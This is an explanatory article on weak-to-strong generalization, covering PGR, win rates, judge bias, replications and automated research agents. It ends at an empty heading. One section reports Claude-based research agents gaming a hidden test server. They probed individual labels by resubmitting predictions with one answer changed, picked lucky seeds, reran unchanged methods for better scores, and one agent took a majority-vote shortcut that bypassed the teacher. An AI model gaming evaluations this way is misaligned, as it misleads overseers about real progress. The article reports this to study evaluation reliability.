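# Whether students that surpass weak teachers still do so under a different judge

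## What it means for a student to surpass its teacher, and who decides

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained on the output of a weaker model performs better than the weaker one. The weaker model is the teacher and the stronger one the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which nobody could yet test directly, so they used a small language model teaching a large one as a rough analogy. Another motive for using weak teachers is to save money, since expert answers are expensive and small models produce answers for almost nothing.

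A judge decides whether the student's answers are better than the teacher's. For arithmetic, the judge can be an answer key. No key exists for a request like "explain this clause to a tenant", so researchers often use another language model as the judge, which is faster and cheaper than a panel of people. These model judges have known biases, including toward long answers and answers from models related to them. A reported win may therefore reflect a better student or a biased judge, and repeating the comparison with a different judge is one way to tell which.

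*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports a student that outscored its teacher. The student started as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The teacher, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, has 3 billion. The teacher and a still smaller model answered the same set of about 265,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the student to favour the teacher's answers. Averaged over eleven benchmarks, the teacher scored 57.5, while the student rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Most of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, but one, AlpacaEval 2, relies on a model judge.

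Individual benchmarks also differ from the average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student scored 42.6, well above the starting model's 31.2 but far below the teacher's 63.1.

### How a teacher's output gets into a student

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by adjusting its parameters to make each answer more probable given its prompt. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes SFT as the stage that teaches formatting and lays the base for following instructions. Imitating a weaker model can make a model perform worse. When Geng and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from weaker models, its average score over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1.

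Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. The steps are larger for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so a weak teacher's answers can still help. Training on the same weak answers arranged in pairs raised the Llama model's average slightly, to 64.5. Lambert adds that preference tuning largely changes style, with a smaller gain in capability, and critics suspect that model judges overrate style.

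A reward model gives an answer a single quality score. Developers fit it to a collection of human choices between answers, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. In the older training pipeline, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In the literature on weak teachers, the reward model is sometimes the student and sometimes the judge.

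### Four claims that share a name

Papers use "surpass", "outperform" and "exceed" for at least four different comparisons:

1. The student beats its teacher.
2. The student beats its starting model.
3. The student beats the same model trained on human labels.
4. The student approaches the same model trained on correct labels, usually called the ceiling.

A student can surpass its teacher and still be worse than it was before training. Suppose that on one test the teacher scores 50, the starting model 65 and the trained student 58, with a ceiling of 70. A paper's title could truthfully say that the student surpassed its teacher, since it scored 8 points higher, but training lowered the student's own score by 7 points.

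The risk is greatest when the starting model is already a finished chat assistant, since it may outscore the teacher before the teacher has taught it anything. Burns and colleagues started from models that had only learned to predict text, for which a "before" score is less obvious. Still, they found that their largest models did well on many tasks after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, so a fair "before" score should include that kind of prompting.

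Beating human labels is a narrower claim, which Tao and Li (2024) isolated in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They trained two copies of each student on the same pairs of answers. The copies differed only in whether a model with 125 million parameters or crowd workers had picked the better answer in each pair. A win for the small model's labels would show that they were more useful than the crowd's, but not how accurate either set was, because crowd workers also make mistakes.

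*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) offers a related, practical test. The teacher has usually been trained on a small set of trustworthy labels, which could be used to train the strong model directly. The paper defines an "outperforming ratio" as the error of a strong model trained directly on those labels, divided by the error of the student that learned through the teacher. A ratio below 1 means the strong model does better when trained without the teacher.

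The comparison with the ceiling needs correct labels, which are easy to get for chess puzzles but harder for conversation. In the reward-modelling experiments of Burns and colleagues, the "correct" label was whichever answer human raters had preferred. The ceiling in those experiments was a model trained on human labels, so the third and fourth comparisons in the list use the same standard.

### The performance gap recovered

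Burns and colleagues turned the comparison with the ceiling into a number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its errors, would have a PGR of 0. Good weak-to-strong results therefore depend on the student not copying some of the teacher's errors, even though it was trained to imitate the teacher.

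The formula does not include the starting model's score. With the invented scores used earlier, it gives (58 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.4, a respectable result even though training had made the student worse.

PGR is also unreliable when the teacher's and ceiling's scores are close, because any error in the scores is divided by the small gap between them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the teacher scores 11.4% on 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling scores 19.6%. If a student scored 15%, chance in the choice of problems could alone move that score by about 3 points either way, which would change PGR by almost 0.4 even if the other two scores were exact. If the teacher outscores the ceiling, the denominator is negative and PGR becomes meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks such cases as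 invalid.

Researchers still use PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 within five days. The researchers also scored the strong model with a carefully written prompt and no training, which gives a measure of its ability before training that PGR leaves out. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes a shortcut on the mathematics task. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. The researchers disqualified the entry. A high PGR means the student got close to the ceiling, but the teacher's labels may not be the reason.

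### Win rates and their margin of error

Open-ended answers have no accuracy to plug into such a formula. Researchers report a win rate instead, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to a reference model's. AlpacaEval, which many of the papers on weak teachers use, is typical. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, the model under test and a fixed reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is the better one, and the win rate is the average. A model compared with itself gets 50%. (A later version also adjusts for the length of the answers.)

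A win rate depends on which model the student is compared against. Geng and colleagues' student had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.1% against GPT-4 Turbo, so it lost more often than it won. It surpassed its teacher only in the sense that the teacher scored 17.8% against the same model. When two students are compared directly, as in Tao and Li's experiment, a win rate of 50% means a tie.

A win rate comes from a sample of prompts, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. If each prompt is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate *p* over *n* prompts is

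$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. With 100 prompts and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. With 805 prompts it is about 3.5 points either way. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities instead of plain wins and losses, which makes the true margin a little smaller than this formula suggests.

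Tao and Li had GPT-4 compare their students on 100 prompts and found win rates near 50%, which they interpreted as competitive with human feedback. They may well be right, but with so few prompts, a student with a true win rate of only 43% could easily produce the same result.

Comparing two models through a shared reference adds uncertainty, because both win rates carry error. If both models score near 50% on 805 prompts and their scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.9 points. Miller recommends taking the difference prompt by prompt, since models tend to find the same prompts hard. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin drops to about 3.5 points. For very small tests, the standard 95% interval is too narrow. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), that interval for win-or-lose scores contained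 the true value only 72% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100, while an alternative, the Wilson interval, stayed close to 95% throughout.

Many reported gains are far too large for chance in the choice of prompts to explain. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports an average gain of about 16.5% over its starting models on AlpacaEval 2 and a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard, and the error margins on its scores are mostly under 3 points. A judge's bias might still explain a gain of that size. The standard error doesn't measure this bias, because adding prompts reduces sampling error but leaves the bias unchanged.

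If a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time will score 60% on average, regardless of the number of questions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates on a separate set of answers with known labels and widens the interval to match. The labelled set then limits how narrow the interval can get, however many answers the judge scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) observed the problem in 4,676 chatbot comparisons that people had also voted on. Nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and a single prompt wording did reasonably well at 100 comparisons. At 2,000, they contained the target value only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on one judge's opinion.

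### Changing the judge

A model judge has three obvious replacements. Human raters are the people whose preferences the model judge was meant to predict, but they are slow, disagree with one another, and somewhat favour long, polished answers themselves. A model judge from another developer's family removes any bias towards related models but keeps whatever biases all model judges share. Checkable tasks, such as arithmetic, code with tests or chess puzzles, can be scored without relying on preferences.

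Testing a student on tasks with checkable answers changes what is being measured as well as the judge. A student may have learned to write clearer and more helpful letters without getting better at algebra, so a flat mathematics score would not show that the judge of its letters was wrong. The fairest comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes only the judge. Few papers do this, so much of the evidence comes from students that happened to be tested on both judged and checkable tasks.

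A claim that a student surpasses its teacher can hold under a new judge to different degrees. At the weakest, the student still comes out ahead. A stronger result is that the ranking of methods stays the same, which matters to anyone choosing between them. The strongest is that the gain stays the same size. For example, a model judge might find that method A raises a student's win rate from 20% to 40% and method B raises it from 20% to 32%, while human raters, given the same answers, find that A raises it from 20% to 25% and B from 20% to 28%. Both methods still help, but B is now better, and A has lost three-quarters of its gain. The sizes of gains can be compared only on the same scale, since a 3-point gain in accuracy on a mathematics test may be more impressive than a 20-point gain in win rate.

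Replacement judges, especially people, usually score fewer prompts than the original judge did, so the second test is often too small to confirm or refute the first. For example, suppose a student's win rate against its rival is 60% over 805 prompts with a model judge and 54% over 100 prompts with human raters. The 95% confidence interval for the human result runs from about 44% to 64%. That range includes both the original 60% and a 50% tie, so the human result neither confirms nor refutes the claim that the student is better.

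## GPT-4 taught by GPT-2, and later tests against known labels

The experiments that gave weak-to-strong generalization its name used no model judge. Burns and colleagues scored each student against existing labels, so a judge's preference for long answers or for models related to it cannot explain why the students beat their teachers. The result can still mislead in other ways, most of which involve the labels.

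"GPT-4 taught by GPT-2" is shorthand, because the "GPT-2-level" teacher was a small pretrained model from the GPT-4 family rather than GPT-2 itself. Every model in the experiments came from that family, which spanned a ten-million-fold range in pretraining compute. For each task, the researchers split the data in half. The teacher learned from correct labels on one half and then labelled the other half, and the student trained on those labels.

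The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as reading comprehension, ethics and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. For chess, the model received the moves of a game so far and had to write the best next move. Teacher and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and another 5,000 served as the test. In the reward-modelling task, the model received a conversation and two replies, and had to predict which one a human labeller had preferred. Those comparisons came from OpenAI's private data for training ChatGPT.

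Students beat their teachers in almost every pairing of sizes. Their PGR varied a great deal.

| Task group | What counts as correct | PGR, plain method | PGR with the best addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | The dataset's label | About 0.25 for the smallest teacher and largest student; often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student, with a "confidence loss" |
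| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; can exceed 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size pass the labels along |
| Reward modelling | The reply a person preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Higher by 0.1 to 0.2 after extra training on the text of the conversations |

Burns and colleagues say in their introduction that the plain method recovers about half of the performance gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model teaches GPT-4. Their detailed results give a median of about a quarter for the smallest teacher and the largest student, so "about half" is generous for the hardest case. With the confidence loss, GPT-4 taught by a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance.

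### How the confidence loss works

The plain method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. With unlimited data, the student would end up copying the teacher's mistakes too. The confidence loss mixes the student's own current opinion into the target:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s$$

Here *w* is the teacher's probability that the answer is yes, *s* is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight given to the student's prediction.

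Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student currently gives it 0.2. Under the plain method, the target is 0.7, and training pulls the student towards the teacher. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, and training pushes the student slightly further from the teacher.

α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn what the task is. After that the method pays off only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. This is likelier when a very small model teaches a very large one, and that is where Burns and colleagues found the biggest gains. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

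Under the plain method, students often agreed with their teacher at a rate noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so they were copying some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the questions the teacher got wrong.

In another experiment, the researchers used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the strong model's internal activations. It scored 72% on average across a set of language tasks. After they trained the strong model on the weak labels, a classifier fitted the same way scored 78%. Fully training the strong model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the weak teacher's flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the student's activations. This isn't a usable method, since the classifier needs correct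 labels, but it suggests that the student was learning the task itself and not just learning to imitate the teacher.

### Chess students that training made worse

Chess is the clearest of the three tests because the right move doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is also the one where surpassing the teacher means least. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, all by fairly strong players, so they could already solve some puzzles without further training. Burns and colleagues report that some strong students with much weaker teachers matched or beat those teachers but scored lower than they had before the teaching.

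For a given teacher, PGR on chess also fell as the student grew. To counter this, the researchers tried bootstrapping, in which the small model teaches a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest model. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as it had before. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks in early trials, and none on reward modelling.

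On the language tasks too, a good deal of the student's ability was available without training. The researchers tested the strong model on seven of the datasets with five examples labelled by the weak teacher in the prompt. For the largest students, this worked at least as well as plain training on the teacher's labels. Training with the confidence loss generally still did better, so some of the gain remains when the student is compared with a well-prompted starting model.

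### When the correct answer is a preference

Recovery was weakest on reward modelling, the only task group that resembles judging a chatbot's answers. It was weak even though the student in the headline comparison was at about the level of GPT-3.5, which made it closer to its teacher than GPT-4 would have been. Burns and colleagues list the difference in recovery between reward modelling and the language tasks as an open question.

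Disagreement among human raters is a tempting explanation, but random disagreement can't account for it. Suppose raters pick the worse reply at random in a share *q* of pairs. A model that picks the better reply with probability *a* then agrees with the raters with probability

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + (1-2q)\,a$$

The noise scales and shifts the accuracies of teacher, student and ceiling in the same way, so its effect cancels out of PGR. With *q* at 25%, true accuracies of 60%, 66% and 80% would be measured as 55%, 58% and 65%, and PGR would be 0.3 in both cases. But the noise would halve the gap between teacher and ceiling, which makes PGR less precise.

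Biases that raters share can still affect the score. If raters favour long replies, the ceiling model learns this from their choices, and the test labels reflect it too. Where length swayed the raters, a student that picked up the same bias from its teacher's labels would score higher than one that judged only quality. Removing the model judge therefore doesn't remove every bias from the score. Tao and Li object to measuring performance by accuracy on human preference labels at all. In this case, though, the gains were smallest where these labels were used, so the labels can't have inflated the main result.

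The best improvement on this task came from first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people had preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Some of those replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from better writing than its teacher could supply.

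Average accuracy can also hide where a student goes wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examined four ways of training a student on two public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, focusing on whether the student becomes confidently wrong on examples in the teacher's blind spots. Two students with the same accuracy, and so the same PGR, could differ greatly in this respect. The variance of the strong model's confidence gave some early warning of such failures, and how closely student and teacher varied together was a weaker signal.

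### How correct labels got into the experiments

The method is meant for settings where nobody has correct labels. Burns and colleagues did have correct labels, and acknowledge checking students against them many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of these checks, they kept the full-size GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development, and tuned the settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets. The largest student's score of nearly 0.8 therefore comes mostly from a model and data that were not used for tuning.

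The paper's headline chart shows the best method for each task: the confidence loss for language, bootstrapping for chess, and the extra text training for reward modelling. This choice is harder to defend, because no method worked on every task and someone without correct labels would not have known which to use.

The researchers did not use correct labels to decide when to stop training. This choice matters because students of a much weaker teacher often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit its errors. On the language tasks, the researchers stopped when the student best matched the teacher's labels on a set of held-out questions. They estimated that stopping at the best point according to the correct labels would have added about 0.1 to PGR on these tasks, and about 0.05 on reward modelling, where they did not stop early.

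The confidence loss uses a smaller piece of outside knowledge. When it rounds the student's predictions to 0 or 1, it sets the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes. This is right for these datasets because the researchers had balanced them. The balancing made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share of yes answers from the teacher's predictions.

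The teacher also learned from correct labels, on half of each dataset. The two halves are about the same size, so a strong model trained directly on the teacher's half should score near the ceiling, above nearly all the students. By the test proposed in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, those labels would have been better used to train the strong model directly. The experiment was meant to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves, so this isn't a flaw in it, but the result offers no way to save money on these tasks.

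Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about humans supervising superhuman models. First, the student had probably seen similar questions with good human answers during pretraining, so the weak labels only had to bring out what it had already read. A superhuman model would have no such texts to draw on. Second, a superhuman model would be very good at predicting what people say, so it could copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 could copy a small model's errors.

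They tested the first worry with image models. AlexNet, an early image classifier, taught a much stronger vision model that had learned from images alone, without category labels. The student still did significantly better than AlexNet. But nearly all of this evidence concerns students that choose between labels. Even in chess, the student wrote only a single move. Later work on reasoning tasks took up the harder question of longer written answers.

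### The result in open models

OpenAI's models and its ChatGPT data are private, so outsiders could not rerun the original experiments. EleutherAI repeated the language part with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B. The researchers used the original 22 datasets and three more. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of the 25, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its teacher on the other 21. The team used only the teacher's labels to decide when to stop training, so the basic finding doesn't depend on having correct labels for that step.

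EleutherAI also used a different score, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. Unlike accuracy, this measure doesn't depend on where the cut-off between yes and no falls, so a student that had only learned a better cut-off than its teacher would not have scored higher.

The confidence loss fared less well. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, and a fair coin would do that well only about 1% of the time. But two tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Where it did worse than plain training, the gap must have been large compared with many of its wins. This doesn't contradict the original result, because the confidence loss also made little difference on OpenAI's chart at the sizes where EleutherAI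 estimated its own models would fall.

Most of the other attempts at improvement failed. Having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself brought no consistent gain over two rounds. Dropping the 10% of labels that conflicted most with the strong model's internal activations gave worse results than plain training.

Gains also shrink when the test data differ from the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports text-classification tests of this kind on two pairs of open models, with results averaged over three runs for each.

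| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Plain method | Confidence loss | RAVEN (three teachers) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 70.8% |

RAVEN, the method the paper proposes, reached PGRs of about 0.75 and 0.86, far better than the plain method's 0.11 and 0.30. But the accuracy gap between teacher and ceiling is only about four points, so a change of 0.4 points moves PGR by about 0.1. Under the plain method, the Llama student surpassed its teacher by less than half a point. Another published method left both students below their teachers.

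Students have therefore also beaten weak teachers on labelled questions outside OpenAI, with different models and a different score. The confidence loss has not yet produced a similarly large improvement in small open models.

### Claude agents and a PGR of 0.97

Wen and colleagues returned to chat preferences, the kind of task on which the original methods had done worst. Their teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and their student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model that had been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. The student had to pick the better of two replies. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human ratings, and the test added questions from the benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Known labels again served as the judge, this time on a server the agents could not access directly.

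Two of the researchers reached the human PGR of 0.23 by tuning four earlier methods by hand. The agents that reached 0.97 ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and could read the others' findings.

The winning ideas rely heavily on what the student can do before training. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, works like this:

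1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly and how steadily it leans.
2. Estimate how often the teacher's label is wrong, depending on the teacher's confidence and the strong model's leaning.
3. Combine the two sources by Bayes' rule into a new probability for each pair.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its improved predictions to repeat the estimate, twice in all.

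To see what this does to a single label, suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, while the teacher picks B. Suppose also that on pairs like this the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The new probability for A is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

The teacher's vote has lowered the probability slightly without reversing the strong model's prediction. Another method, which scored 0.93, searches the strong model's activations, without using labels, for a consistent signal of which reply is better. It then uses the teacher's labels to determine which end of the signal means "better" and to help choose which examples the student should train on most. These students came close to their ceiling, but a good part of what they learned came from the strong model itself.

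The researchers tested two of these ideas on other tasks, judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice that of the hand-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on the strong model's predictions before it was trained on the task, which were much poorer for code.

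A trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, also showed no clear gain. The researchers adapted one method to it, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 has no reported trial at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely, by asking for a single letter, A or B, with no reasoning first. For now, the evidence for these methods comes from one pair of small models.

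### How a hidden answer key leaks

The agents never saw the test labels. They submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score, with no limit on the number of submissions. Each score gives a little information about the labels, so with enough scores an agent can fit its method to that particular test.

Choosing the method with the highest test score can inflate PGR without any intent to cheat. Suppose 100 methods each have a true accuracy of 75%, and the test has 2,500 pairs. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 0.87 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.2 points too high on average. That inflates PGR by about 0.11 if the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, and by more than 0.5 if the gap is four points, as in the text-classification tests above. Similar models tend to miss the same questions, so the real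 effect is usually smaller.

Some agents went further and trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, or "seed". They picked the copy with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues point out that unlimited scoring in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between models. The chosen copy's test score was therefore no longer a fair estimate of how it would do on new data.

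Agents could even use the server to find individual labels. An agent submitted the same predictions twice with a single answer changed, and whichever version scored higher contained the correct answer. Agents did this for the five pairs they were least sure of. Five labels add at most half a point of accuracy on a test of 1,000 pairs, but the same method could reveal more. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

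Neither gaming nor lucky selection is likely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up, and they had picked this pair of models partly for the large gap between them, which leaves less room for luck to account for the gain. The best evidence for a real gain is that the method transferred to mathematics, where it had not been developed. The last few hundredths are less certain, and the comparison with the human researchers isn't quite even, since two people working for a week presumably tried far fewer variations.

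Testing on unfamiliar questions, a common safeguard against this kind of overfitting, was not enough here. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited quirks of the datasets also did well on the separate, supposedly different test questions. For example, some agents found that they could group programs by which model had written them and learn which groups were usually correct. A harder set of programs from the same models would show the same pattern. Wen and colleagues recommend checking such methods on entirely new datasets.

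Some of the same researchers used that safeguard in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the researchers kept back one benchmark that the agents were not told about and received no scores from. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. When the agents optimized for just one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over. The study does not replicate the 0.97, because it had no weak teacher and some of its benchmarks used a model judge.

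The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. After that, they treated the benchmark as validation data too, and used a separate audit that had played no part in the selection as the final test. They also acknowledge that an agent team's best score is biased upwards because it is picked from about 150 noisy scores.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

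## Reasoning models taught by weaker ones, scored on checkable answers

Weak models have also taught stronger ones to write out whole solutions to mathematics and science problems. The judge is a program that compares the final answer with the known one and ignores the working. This rules out the biases of model judges, but the program accepts a right answer even if the student reached it by faulty reasoning or remembered it.

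### More attempts from a cheaper teacher

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked which of two models should write the training solutions if both get the same computing budget. Their main pair was Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, open models from Google. A model with *P* parameters needs roughly 2*P* operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. If both models write solutions of about the same length, equal cost means

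$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}} \times S_{\text{strong}}$$

where *S* is the number of attempts at each problem. The 9B model therefore gets three attempts for every one by the 27B model. The researchers tried a low budget (3 attempts against 1) and a high one (30 against 10), threw away every solution with a wrong final answer, and used the rest for supervised fine-tuning.

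The smaller model's extra attempts more than made up for its lower accuracy. At the low budget on MATH, the share of problems solved at least once was 11 percentage points higher for the 9B model than for the larger one, and the 9B model produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem.

In the weak-to-strong condition, the researchers trained the 27B model once on the 9B model's solutions and once on its own. Training on the weaker model's solutions gave higher accuracy, by a relative 5.8% and 4.3% on MATH at the two budgets, and by 1.2% and 1.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Because MATH accuracy was in the low forties, the 5.8% gain is only about 2.4 percentage points, and the 1.2% gain on GSM8K is about one point. The consistency of the results is more convincing than their size, since across three students, two datasets and two budgets, the weaker model's data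 gave better results in 11 of 12 comparisons and equal results in the other. In the later conference version, Bansal and colleagues report that the weaker model's data also gave better results with Llama models.

The paper claims that, for the same money, the 27B student learned more from the weaker 9B model than from itself. This claim doesn't rest on the 27B model outscoring the 9B one, which is unsurprising. The advantage depended on the 9B model getting more attempts, and when both models wrote the same number of solutions, the student learned more from the 27B model's data. On Functional MATH, a variant of the same test, the student did about equally well with either source.

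The claim also depends on filtering the solutions with an answer key. Without filtering, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions ended in a wrong answer, and the 27B model's data was slightly better. Filtering with a model judge cut the share of wrong answers to about 25%, but the 27B model's data was still slightly better. The cheaper model kept its advantage without a key when Gemini 1.5 Flash was compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, where 35 Flash attempts could be bought for the price of one Pro attempt. The students in that comparison were Gemma models learning from Gemini, so this was ordinary teaching by commercial models, not weak-to-strong teaching.

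### Small teachers that write long solutions

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger gains. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained to reason at length, using reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Each teacher wrote one solution per training problem, and larger Qwen2.5 models learned to imitate the solutions. The paper compared training on all the solutions, only those with correct answers, and only those with wrong answers. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test.

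| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | After all solutions | After correct ones only | After wrong ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 83.2 |

The second row shows the main result. A teacher slightly worse than the student raised the student's score by 18.8 points, almost to the 80.2 that the same student reached when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues report this as a "reasoning gap recovered" of 94%, which is PGR with the reinforcement-trained student as the ceiling.

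In the first row, training on all of the 0.5B teacher's solutions recovered 41% of the gap, even though it lowered the student's score by 8 points. In the last row, the "weak" teacher was smaller than its student but began 20 points ahead of it.

Training on solutions with wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on the unfiltered mixture. The one-point difference in the second row is well within chance on 500 problems. The students may have learned a way of working more than particular facts. The 7B student reached 71.2 with the 1.5B reasoning teacher but only 67.2 with a 32B teacher that had no training in long reasoning. In one worked example, the student's solution grew from 307 tokens to 984 and kept the teacher's structure while correcting its arithmetic.

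Some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers in a form the scoring program can read. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options, the untrained 7B student scored 14.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the program couldn't read some of its answers. Training on the wrong-answer solutions raised its score to 35.9%. The paper's claim that some students beat reinforcement learning is also less certain than it looks. On AMC, a competition test with 40 problems, the 7B student scored 62.5% against 57.5% for reinforcement learning, a difference of only two problems (25 right answers against 23).

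### Weak models as critics

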